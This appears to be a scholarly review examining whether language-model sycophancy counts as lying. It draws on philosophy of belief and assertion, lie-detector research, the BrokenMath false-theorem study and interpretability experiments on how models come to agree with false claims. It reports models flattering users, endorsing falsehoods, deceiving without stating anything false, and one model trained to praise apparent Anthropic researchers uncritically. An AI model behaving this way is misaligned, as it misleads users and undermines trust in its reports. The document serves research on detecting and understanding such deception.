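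More recent work gives more support to the view that language models can have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet the conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation. One of their examples is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without being given the rules or the board. Probes could still read the state of each of the 64 squares from its activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

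Believing takes more than representing the world. In folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, a belief also shapes what someone does. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that language models meet this condition suggestive but inconclusive. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Sycophancy can be evidence for either answer. A model that tells one user that the capital of Australia is Canberra and another that it is Sydney is unstable about geography, but it may be very stable in pleasing each user.

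### Who is asserting?

To lie, a model that represents Canberra as Australia's capital would still have to assert that the capital is Sydney. Viebahn, whose definition of lying rests on commitment, doubts that current models can assert anything. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for assertion. A speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A base model meets neither requirement. Fine-tuning for correctness may give its outputs the function of describing, but it doesn't give users a way to sanction the model.

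Users do give bad answers a thumbs-down, and developers may train on that feedback. The training alters a later version of the model, so although it looks a little like punishment, it is hard to say what the assistant that gave the answer has lost. A human adviser who got capitals wrong to please her clients would lose their trust and perhaps her job. Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which people make through an AI system. A company might then be answerable for its assistant's "you're right". But nobody at the company has ever had a view about the provincial museum, so the company's assertion would lack the disbelief that lying requires.

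Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about causal knowledge. He relies on computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that nobody can learn causes from correlations alone. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Prayer may bring rain, or droughts may lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain. To choose between these explanations, a learner needs causal assumptions that didn't come from the data, and on Pearl's view standard language models start with none.

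Tiehen argues that understanding minds means having a causal theory of them, in which beliefs and desires produce actions, so a model that can't grasp causes can't grasp beliefs. Tiehen also adapts an analysis of assertion from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, in which asserting something means intending a listener to believe it by recognising that intention. On this analysis, a system with no concept of belief can't assert anything, because it can't intend a listener to believe something.

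Models do well on tests of reasoning about other minds. In one study, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about sixth-order mental states (I know that you believe that I want you to imagine, and so on), compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that GPT-4 could do this using statistical relations between words like "belief" and "intention". He concedes that Pearl's claim is controversial, and that his own conclusion may not follow if asserting something only means expressing a belief.

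The premise about learning seems the weakest. Pre-training is passive, but reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to how its own answers score, which is closer to intervening than to reading church records. When people provide the scores, the model can learn how its words affect them. Strawson's analysis also fits agreement badly, since people can assert things that their listeners already believe.

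### Playing a character

Some researchers attribute beliefs and intentions to a character that the model plays. *Mask or Mind?*, a work in progress by Berger and Dung, distinguishes several versions of this view. In Shanahan's version, a chat assistant is always role-playing. If someone instructs it to sell cars for more than they are worth, the character intends to deceive the buyer, but the model intends nothing. On the persona selection view, a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant. Other researchers treat only some behaviour as role-play, typically replies to prompts that read like fiction.

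The role-play view doesn't determine which character the model is playing in the Sydney exchange. The character might be a flatterer who knows the capital, or someone the user has persuaded. Berger and Dung point out that a role-play theorist can explain honesty and deception equally well after the fact. Role-play also doesn't excuse the answer, because the user asked a sincere question and hasn't agreed to take part in a fiction.

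Berger and Dung suggest ways to test the view. If a model's behaviour followed incentives more closely than cues about the character, that would be evidence that the intentions belong to the model itself. Researchers can also check whether an internal truth signal changes with the character. Berger and Dung cite work from 2026 in which it did. This makes it harder to tell what the model itself believes, because a signal that marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true might reflect the belief of the character. If a model never dropped its character, though, it would be hard to say how playing someone with those beliefs differed from having them.

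### Weaker attitudes and degrees of deception

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, another work in progress, Thormann tries to define deception without deciding whether models have minds. Thormann's "generalised" beliefs and desires are functional states that together cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system desires if its beliefs are true. They must also be separable, so that a different belief combined with the same desire can lead to different behaviour. A thermostat meets this definition because its temperature reading and its target can vary independently, but a table does not.

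A system deceives strategically if it causes a false belief, or prevents a true one, while believing the opposite of what it conveys. It must also want this effect on the listener and act because it believes the action will achieve it. The definition covers agreeing with a user who is already mistaken because it includes preventing true beliefs.

Thormann doubts that ordinary sycophancy meets this standard. A model may agree simply because it received poor ratings for contradicting users, much as an opossum plays dead out of fear, without planning to change what the predator believes. Agreement would count as strategic if the model adjusted it flexibly to what each listener was disposed to believe. Thormann also mentions the stranger possibility that training a model to satisfy users could give it the false belief that all their ideas are works of genius. Its flattery would then be sincere,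 so a lie detector should not flag it.

Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, sets a lower requirement, under which a system can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Systems that meet this requirement differ along five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness.

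Thormann objects that the minimum also covers honest mistakes. Suppose a model has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, and it wins a user's approval by citing one of those forums. It has spread a false belief and achieved its goal, but it has reported what it represents as true. This would be a serious objection to a definition of lying, but Dung isn't offering one. The dimensions are useful for sycophancy because they allow a mixed verdict. For example, a model could be strongly inclined to endorse errors but have hardly any explicit representation of the person it misleads.

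### The stand-ins researchers use

People who build lie detectors need labelled examples now, so they replace belief and intention with things they can measure. For belief, they usually substitute the model's answer to a neutral prompt. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, likewise kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

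This criterion is easy to apply, needs no access to activations and filters out most plain ignorance. But it relies on measurements from one context to draw conclusions about another. Cooney and colleagues note that a prompt to play a role may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely. A user's objection could have the same effect, and with better reason, because an objection is evidence. A single correct answer may also be luck, since a model that gives the museum's date a probability of 70% will name it most of the time. As in the Sydney exchange, a departure from the neutral answer does not show whether the model's estimate also changed.

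Lies that come from training are even harder to verify. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other teams had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore trained 13 of their own, whose hidden beliefs show up in their written reasoning. One believes that its user is female. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the speaker is a woman and writes the feminine *allée*, but if the user asks, it denies having any information about the user's gender. That is good evidence of belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, because the model relies on the belief when it translates. The researchers admit that this approach is circular, since they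 can verify a lie only if they can already detect the belief in some setting.

A truth signal in the activations is useful because researchers can record it while the model is agreeing, but a signal that detects one sort of lie may miss another. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use activations or output probabilities. Their median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie, where 0.50 is chance. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. Nobody instructs an assistant to be sycophantic in ordinary use, so the lower figures are probably the better guide. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, reports that some models reliably deceive without saying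 anything false. For example, a truth signal could fail to flag an assistant that told a user who believed Sydney was Australia's capital that it is the first city most people think of.

To test for intention, researchers can change who appears to be listening and see whether the answer changes. They learn more by keeping the listener's opinion fixed and varying what the listener knows or could check, since any sycophantic model will respond when a user who thinks the answer is Sydney is swapped for one who doesn't. Even then, a model following a fixed rule can appear to be planning. One of Cooney and colleagues' models gives uncritical praise when the user seems to be a researcher at Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else, a habit it learned through fine-tuning on examples. Flexible adjustment to unfamiliar listeners would be better evidence of intention. Thormann proposes looking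 inside the model, at the end of a deceptive answer, for a representation of the listener acquiring a false belief, and then disrupting that representation to see whether the model deceives less effectively.

### Proving a theorem and its opposite

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, tested belief through behaviour. They took 501 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2025 and had a model rewrite each one as a plausible but false theorem, which a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then checked. They then asked other models to prove the false theorems. GPT-5 produced a bogus proof 28.5% of the time, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B 55.5% and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.1%.

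A model that gives a bogus proof of a false theorem P might believe P and be trying to prove it in good faith. To test this, Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to prove the negation of each P, which is true. It attempted to do so in 97.7% of cases, and the remaining failures came from misreading the problem. The researchers conclude that the prompt dictates the model's behaviour. They make a stronger claim when describing their method, writing that the model's answer follows the user's incorrect belief "rather than its own understanding".

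The figures support only part of this. If Qwen3-4B tries to prove P in 55.5% of cases and not-P in 97.7%, it must try to prove both for at least 53% of the problems. It therefore has no firm belief in P that survives a change of instruction. But the figures don't establish that the model is insincere. It would be insincere if it recognised P as false and wrote the proof anyway, but not if it had no view about P or took whatever it had to prove as given, as students do when an exercise begins "Show that".

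The 97.7% also counts attempts. Qwen3-4B solves 33.6% of the original problems, so it is doubtful that nearly all its disproofs were sound, and an unsound disproof is not evidence that the model recognized the theorem as false. Obedience alone doesn't explain the results either, because an entirely obedient model would have tried to prove the false theorems as often as the true ones. The 42-point gap means that a theorem's truth affected what the model attempted on many problems. On the others, the model may not have noticed the flaw.

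Other results in the same study suggest that the models didn't notice the statements were false. On the proof problems, Qwen3-4B went along with the false version in 67.0% of cases where it couldn't solve the original and in 43.8% where it could. Telling it to check the statement before starting cut its overall rate from 55.5% to 43.7%. In another experiment, the researchers made the false theorem look like the model's own idea. The weaker models became up to 15.6 points more likely to "prove" it, which is hard to explain as deference to a user's opinion.

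The 43.8% figure gives the strongest grounds for suspecting insincerity, since the model was able to do better on those problems, but solving a problem on one occasion doesn't show that the model spotted the error on another. To establish insincerity, an experimenter would first have to ask the model several times, in neutral wording, whether P is true. For theorems that the model consistently rejects, the experimenter would then request a proof and examine the reasoning or activations at the point where the proof fails. If the model marked that step as invalid and then presented it as sound, it would be doing what the adviser does when she says "Sydney". The negation test doesn't check for this, and it mostly shows that Qwen3-4B tries to prove what it is told to prove.

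## What the model's internals show when it agrees with a false claim

When a model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, there are two main explanations. Its activations may have marked the claim as false until a later part of the network overrode that signal. Or the user's opinion may have influenced the model early enough that it retrieved "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", and nothing inside it contradicted the answer. Researchers have found evidence for both override and biased retrieval, nearly all of it from open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and alter.

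### Finding a direction

A model's activations at each position in a text form a list of numbers (8,192 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B). At every layer, two kinds of component take this list as input and add to it. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process each position separately.

The simplest way to look for a behaviour in these numbers is to compare averages. Researchers collect a set D⁺ of texts that show the behaviour and a set D⁻ of texts that don't. They record the list of numbers h for each text, at the same layer and position, and subtract one average from the other:

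w = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x⁻)

Here |D⁺| and |D⁻| are the number of texts in each set. The result, w, is the difference-in-means direction. If the lists had only two numbers each, with averages of (5, 2) and (1, 2), w would be (4, 0), and we would learn about the behaviour only from the first number.

To score a new text, researchers multiply its activations by w, number by number, and add up the products. With w = (4, 0), a text with activations (4, 7) scores 16 and one with (2, 9) scores 8, so the first text looks more like an example of the behaviour. Researchers usually judge these scores by their AUROC, the probability that a random text with the behaviour scores higher than a random text without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are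 at right angles.

### Testing whether the model uses it

To test whether a direction influences what the model writes, researchers change the activations while the model runs.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, h′ = h + αw, where a positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it. Ablation subtracts the activations' component along the direction, h′ = h − (h · u)u, where u is w scaled to length 1, so they no longer vary along w. Researchers can also ablate a whole attention head by setting its output to zero.

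Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. An experimenter could ask for the capital of Australia once in neutral wording and once with the user's opinion included, then copy the activations at one layer from the neutral run into the opinion run and let the model finish. If it now answers "Canberra", the opinion had changed the answer through the activations at that layer. Repeating this layer by layer shows where the opinion takes effect.

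These methods can produce different results for the same direction. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) derived directions for several forms of sycophancy. Adding them to neutral runs reproduced most of the change in behaviour (98% for one form and 86% for another), but removing them from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%. The directions were enough to produce sycophancy, but the model could evidently be sycophantic without them. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't show how a model ordinarily comes to agree.

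### Agreeing with true and false claims

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internals when it agrees with a false claim (sycophantic agreement) and when it agrees with a true one (genuine agreement). In their example of sycophantic agreement, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model says 5 too. They separately varied whether the reply praised the user ("You are brilliant").

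The questions were about simple arithmetic and basic facts, such as which country a city is in. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so the results don't cover cases like the museum date, where the model is unsure.

In the early layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Activations in those layers separated agreement from disagreement but did not separate the two kinds of agreement. The two directions began to diverge around layer 10. Their cosine similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed distinct from both throughout, with a cosine similarity below 0.2 to each.

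Steering confirmed that these directions could affect the model's behaviour separately. Pushing Qwen3-30B along the sycophantic direction changed its rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed neither genuine agreement nor praise by much more than one point. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering that changed praise by 38.8 points also changed another behaviour by 7.9. The separation also appeared, more weakly, on a harder set of common misconceptions, where the researchers did not check what the model knew.

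A model that echoes a false claim is therefore in a different internal state from one that echoes a true claim, even when both use the same words. That fits the override account but doesn't establish it. The unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim on these easy questions, so the sycophantic replies used to find the directions were apparently written for it. A model may register a mistake when it reads "18 − 12 = 5" in a finished reply but not when it makes the mistake itself.

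The behaviours may also look more or less separate depending on which ones researchers compare. *Gotta Catch them all* found that the forms of sycophancy it studied share a large common component and differ only in smaller ones.

### The case for an override

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the most direct argument that models detect the user's error and then endorse it. The study covers twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

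Pandey wrote trivia prompts in which a user proposes a right or wrong answer and asks, "Am I correct?" Comparing the activations just before the reply showed which attention heads responded most to whether the answer was right. Pandey then made the same comparison for true and false statements on other subjects, with no user opinion.

Mostly the same heads ranked highest both times. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 appeared on both lists, where chance would produce about one. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false comparison with a task that required no judgment of correctness, Gemma's overlap fell to five of 15. Heads on the sycophancy list also tended to matter when the model had been told to lie, though this overlap was usually smaller.

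Setting the output of Gemma's 13 shared heads to zero raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy on plain statements barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. The natural interpretation is that these heads pass on the information that the user is wrong. The model's knowledge of the facts must be stored elsewhere, because it can still judge statements without these heads.

When users offered opinions such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", many of the same heads were active, but the direction they wrote was almost at right angles to the one for factual error (a cosine below 0.14). The average cosines between the directions for sycophancy and for false statements were 0.43 to 0.81. If this also holds for the company name, agreeing with the founder would not involve the signal that marks false claims.

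The error signal also remains after training that changes behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and it agreed with false claims 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for the older model. Of the 72 top heads, 57 were common to sycophancy and falsehood in the older model, and 51 still were in the newer one. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one.

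Pandey then trained two small models with DPO to contradict users who were wrong and agree with users who were right. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on right and wrong user claims still detected false statements about as well as before, with its AUROC falling from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Control models trained on the same prompts with randomly shuffled preferences changed even less.

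Pandey's conclusion that training masks the circuit without removing it is worded too ominously for what the experiments found. A model that has learned to contradict false claims still has to detect them, so the signal should survive successful training. Even with the direction removed, the newer Llama agreed with about 30% of false claims, fewer than the older one did with nothing removed.

A more serious problem is that comparing wrong claims with right ones doesn't isolate the prompts on which the model agreed with a false claim. Gemma-2-2B rejected 72% of the false claims, so its average "wrong" signal could come mainly from prompts where it was about to disagree. The best evidence against this objection comes from Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every false claim in the test set. A probe trained on its activations for right and wrong user claims still identified false statements with an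 AUROC of 0.85. Its activations therefore did distinguish the errors it was endorsing. However, Qwen3-8B was only 50% accurate on plain true-or-false statements, so it may tend to say yes for reasons that have little to do with the user.

The heads' effects also vary by model. Zeroing the shared set made Gemma-2-2B much more sycophantic but lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement by 61 points. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to backup routes in larger models. Removing the direction from the whole network still worked in the 70B model.

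In an override, the right answer should also be ahead in the middle layers and the user's answer ahead at the end. Pandey looked for this with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between runs that resisted the user and runs that gave in was widest before the final layer, then narrowed. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap grew until the end. Pandey takes the narrowing as the mark of an override, but the gap can peak before the final layer even if the runs that gave in never favoured the right answer.

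### The case for biased retrieval

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four-choice science questions. To study only cases in which the model gave in, they kept the questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong option. In one example, the model chooses helium until the user says, "I believe the answer is (B)", where (B) is hydrogen.

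They patched activations from the plain run into the run with the opinion and measured how far the original answer came back. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word or letter. If Δ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the user's answer, then

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion).

Suppose helium leads by 4 in the plain run and trails by 2 in the run with the opinion. If it leads by 1 after patching, recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or one half. A recovery of 0 means patching at that layer didn't change the preference, and 1 means it fully restored the preference from the plain run.

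The researchers also ran a control to separate the effect of the opinion from how the model ordinarily chooses a letter. The control included no opinion, and they swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. The model chose a different letter here too, but only because it correctly followed the text of the answer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, patching had almost no effect on the control until layer 17, where recovery jumped. The logit lens also showed no answer standing out before that layer. In the run with the user's opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12, so the opinion was already influencing the outcome several layers before any answer stood out.

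Patching individual heads revealed two groups. Early "opinion heads" affected the model's answer only when the user had stated an opinion, and a probe could recover the user's answer from their output but largely not the correct one. Later "retrieval heads" affected the answer whether or not the user had stated an opinion, and they encoded whichever answer the model then gave. Replacing the output of four opinion heads with their output from the plain run cut the rate of sycophantic answers in these cases from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

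Chen and colleagues infer that the opinion heads carry a pointer to the user's choice, which the retrieval heads later follow. The opinion heads don't simply copy a letter, since eight of the top ten were the same when the questions had no answer options, and also when the user only described the wrong answer, for instance as "the lightest and most abundant element". Transplanting their output into an unrelated question did little to make the model produce the first question's wrong answer. Most of the opinion heads were already active in the base version of Llama, but had less than half the effect.

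On this account, the opinion redirects the model's search before it is complete, so the model doesn't work out "helium" and then suppress it. The error therefore looks less like pretence and more like a side effect of taking in what other people say. Consistent with this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that weights which support sycophancy also support ordinary updating on new information.

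When Chen and colleagues had the user push back without naming an answer, saying only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the important heads were mostly different, with four of the top ten in common. Several of these heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer and pushed the model away from it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, had also found that only a small set of heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried information about sycophancy in Google's Gemma 3.

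Here the model's internals encode the correct answer while its output abandons it, which is closer to an override. But the model has just written that answer, so the heads may encode it only as "the answer I gave before". Even a sincere change of answer in response to the user's doubt would require keeping track of the old answer to avoid repeating it. To show insincerity, researchers would need to find that the model still represents the old answer as true.

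### A study that both sides can cite

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave multiple-choice questions to seven models of similar size. On average, the models agreed with a user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time. They agreed hardly more often with users who claimed to be experts than with self-described beginners, but "I believe" consistently produced more agreement than "they believe".

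The researchers then used the logit lens on two of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, runs with and without the user's opinion looked alike in the early layers and split between layers 16 and 19, after which the user's answer dominated. Wang and colleagues call this a "structural override of learned knowledge", and Pandey presents the override found in the twelve models as an extension of it. But Wang and colleagues also report that, with an opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". The correct answer never took the lead, so it wasn't literally overridden. The opinion instead kept the model from reaching the answer it would otherwise have given, so the curves fit biased retrieval better than the overriding described in the paper's title.

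Patching in this study can't distinguish between the accounts. Wang and colleagues swapped activations at the layer where the two kinds of run differed most, which in Llama was layer 32, the last one. The swap sharply increased or decreased sycophancy, depending on its direction, but by the last layer the answer is nearly settled. Chen and colleagues' patching is more informative because it finds an effect of the opinion before any answer has emerged.

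The logit lens can also miss information, because it detects only what is already in the form of an output. A signal meaning "the user is wrong" could be present without raising the score of "helium", since a model can represent that hydrogen is the wrong answer without retrieving the right one.

### Do truth probes flag sycophantic answers?

If a model represented its sycophantic answers as false in the same way as ordinary falsehoods, a probe trained on ordinary falsehoods should detect them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction (for example, that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor). To get sycophantic examples, they recorded the model's answers to science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise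 and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophantic lying.

Probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on the others but were close to chance on the sycophantic replies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Training on four kinds at once raised the AUROC to 0.62. It was 0.74 in the base version of the same model, so post-training seems to move sycophantic replies further from other falsehoods.

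A probe trained on all the data, including sycophantic replies, performed well on all of it. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specialised ones, and that narrow training data fails to reveal it. They acknowledge that it may be a blend of the specialised directions. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering it along most of the specialised directions strengthened that preference. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, the general direction is therefore poor evidence of what the model believes.

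They also found that ordinary cosine similarity accounted for only 56% of the variation in how well a probe transferred from one dataset to another. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot accounted for 98%. The low cosines that Vennemeyer and colleagues reported, and that Pandey reported for matters of taste, are therefore weaker evidence of separation than they appear, although Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering results don't depend on them.

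Pandey's probes transferred much better than these, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes the difference to method, arguing that a simple difference in means captures what sycophancy and falsehood share, while a fully trained probe also picks up irrelevant detail. But an appendix to the paper describes the successful probe as a logistic regression on the model's activations, the kind Ying and colleagues used. A more likely explanation is that the studies measured different things.

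| Study | What it compares | Where it reads the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Replies that endorse a false claim and replies that endorse a true one | End of the sentence |
| Pandey | Prompts in which the user is wrong and prompts in which the user is right | Just before the reply |
| Chen and colleagues | The same question with and without the user's wrong opinion | Just before the answer |
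| Ying and colleagues | Replies that switch to the user's answer and replies that keep the original one | Averaged over the reply |

Pandey's results and those of Ying and colleagues can both be correct, because Pandey measured a signal about the user's claim before the model replied, and Ying and colleagues probed the model's own answer. A model's activations could mark the user's claim as false and then not mark the model's answer as false. The prompts also differ, since "Am I correct?" asks the model to judge the claim, while a model can pick a letter on a multiple-choice question without judging what the user said.

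When a user names a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, biased retrieval is the better supported explanation, because Chen and colleagues studied only cases where the model knew the answer and gave in. Pandey's experiments show that models often carry the information that a user is wrong, but they don't show that models carry it while agreeing. A decisive experiment would combine the two approaches by taking questions that a model reliably answers correctly, separating the runs where it gives in from those where it resists, and checking whether the error signal is as strong in both.

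### One matrix in one layer

Other work suggests that deference depends on a small part of the network. In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël examined eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, sycophancy depended on a single MLP weight matrix, a table of learned numbers that transforms the activations. Any matrix can be broken down into components ordered by strength. Compressing the strongest part of this one reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 points, and amplifying it increased sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts.

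The exception was Mistral-7B, where Noël had predicted from the pattern of the weights that the method would fail. Chen and colleagues also found the opinion signal more widely spread in that model. In a companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël reports that aggressive compression also affects other abilities and that the sycophancy measure was a forced choice between answers.

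The intervention does not distinguish between the accounts, because compression could reduce compliance by weakening either an override or the effect of the user's opinion on retrieval. Noël's description of the result, as a conflict between truthfulness and compliance within the same weights, sounds more like the override account.

### Which account would make the agreement a lie

The model's agreement that Sydney is the capital would be insincere only on the override account. If the model endorses the claim while its activations represent it as false, it meets the disbelief condition for lying, provided that this representation counts as a belief. The doubts about assertion and intention would remain.

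If the user's opinion instead biased what the model retrieved, nothing in the model contradicts its answer when it gives it. The agreement is a mistake, not a lie. The model is like an adviser whose mind the user has changed, except that the user may have given no reason.

Pandey doesn't claim to have found lies in this sense. The paper uses "lying" mechanistically, for a signal that separates true from false assertions, and disclaims any conclusion about "phenomenal knowing or intent". The word "know" in the title should be read with the same restriction.

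It is also uncertain how much of this applies to the assistants people use. Chen and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, and even Pandey's largest has 72 billion. The questions were mostly short and had a single right answer, and the models usually replied immediately. Models that reason at length before answering may come to agree differently. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes on several reasoning models had only 55% to 68% accuracy when predicting from the prompt alone whether the model would give in, but accuracy rose by 8 to 18 percentage points during the reasoning. Reading activations only at the end of the prompt would miss much of that process.

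Even a reliable error signal would miss some deceptive agreement, because an answer can mislead without being false. Berger trained truth probes on true and false statements, then tested them on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that was not false. For example, a speaker who is asked what a hippopotamus eats can mislead by saying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, which suggests that hippos are predators. The Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 84% of the lies but only 54% of the misleading answers, and the Gemma-2-9B probe flagged 84% and 47%.

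Training the probes on short dialogues instead of isolated statements raised the share of misleading answers they detected to 74% in Llama and 64% in Gemma, and reduced false alarms on honest answers. In Mistral-7B, the dialogue-trained probe flagged a larger share of the misleading answers than of the lies, so it was probably responding to something other than falsehood.

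## Giving way to the user under uncertainty

If a user's opinion influences what a model retrieves, the model can agree with the user without pretending. Whether it has made a mistake depends on how much weight the opinion deserves. A visitor who disputes a museum's opening date may be reading the correct date from the brochure, so a model that ignored him would be reasoning badly.

### How far an objection should move a model

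A user's statement is evidence for a claim if people are more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule says how strong the evidence is, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.70 corresponds to odds of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

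The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a museum opened in either 1962 or 1974, the model's credence in 1962 is 0.70, and the user says 1974. If users are right about such things 60% of the time, they say "1974" in 40% of cases when the truth is 1962 and in 60% of cases when it is 1974. The likelihood ratio for 1962 is therefore 0.4/0.6, which lowers the odds on 1962 from 2.33 to 1.56 and the model's credence to 0.61. The model should keep 1962 as its answer but be less sure of it.

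If users are right 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. The odds fall to 0.58 and the credence to 0.37, so the model should switch to 1974. If the model starts at 0.99, its odds are 99, and disagreement from a user who is right 80% of the time lowers them only to about 25, a credence of 0.96. With two options, the model should switch when the user's reliability is higher than its credence in its original answer.

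Most questions have more than two possible answers, which can make a specific objection stronger evidence. Suppose there are k options, users are right with probability r, and mistaken users choose evenly among the wrong options. A user who names an option then multiplies its odds against the model's own answer by r(k − 1)/(1 − r). With ten options, even a user who is right half the time multiplies the odds by 9. In practice, though, mistakes cluster on particular wrong answers. Many people who don't know the capital of Australia say Sydney, so a user who says "Sydney" should change a model's confidence in Canberra very little.

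The calculation also assumes that the user brings evidence the model hasn't already counted. He adds nothing if he is repeating himself or a web page that the model learned from in training. If the model treated every repetition as a fresh opinion from a user who is right 60% of the time, its confidence in its own answer would fall from 0.70 to 0.61, then to 0.51 and 0.41, and it would give in the third time.

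### What "Are you sure?" tells a model

A user who asks "Are you sure?" gives no alternative answer and no reason to doubt the first one. The question is evidence of a mistake only if users ask it more often when the model is wrong. If they ask equally often either way, a model with 0.70 confidence in its answer should stay at 0.70. If they ask after 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the odds that the answer is right fall to a third, and the model's confidence should drop to 0.44. Even then, the model may do best to repeat its answer with less confidence, because the remaining 0.56 could be spread over dozens of years, each less likely than its original answer of 1962.

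When an experimenter asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question is no evidence that a particular answer is wrong, but the model has no way to detect this. It was trained on text written by people who may have asked mostly when something looked wrong.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of revision in four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. "Unsupported yielding" is giving up a correct answer when the user pushes back without new information, and "rational updating" is correcting a wrong answer after reading a reference note. Average rates of unsupported yielding ranged from 17.1% in Qwen3-8B to 73.6% in Llama-3.2-3B, and average rates of rational updating ranged from 53.7% to 64.1%.

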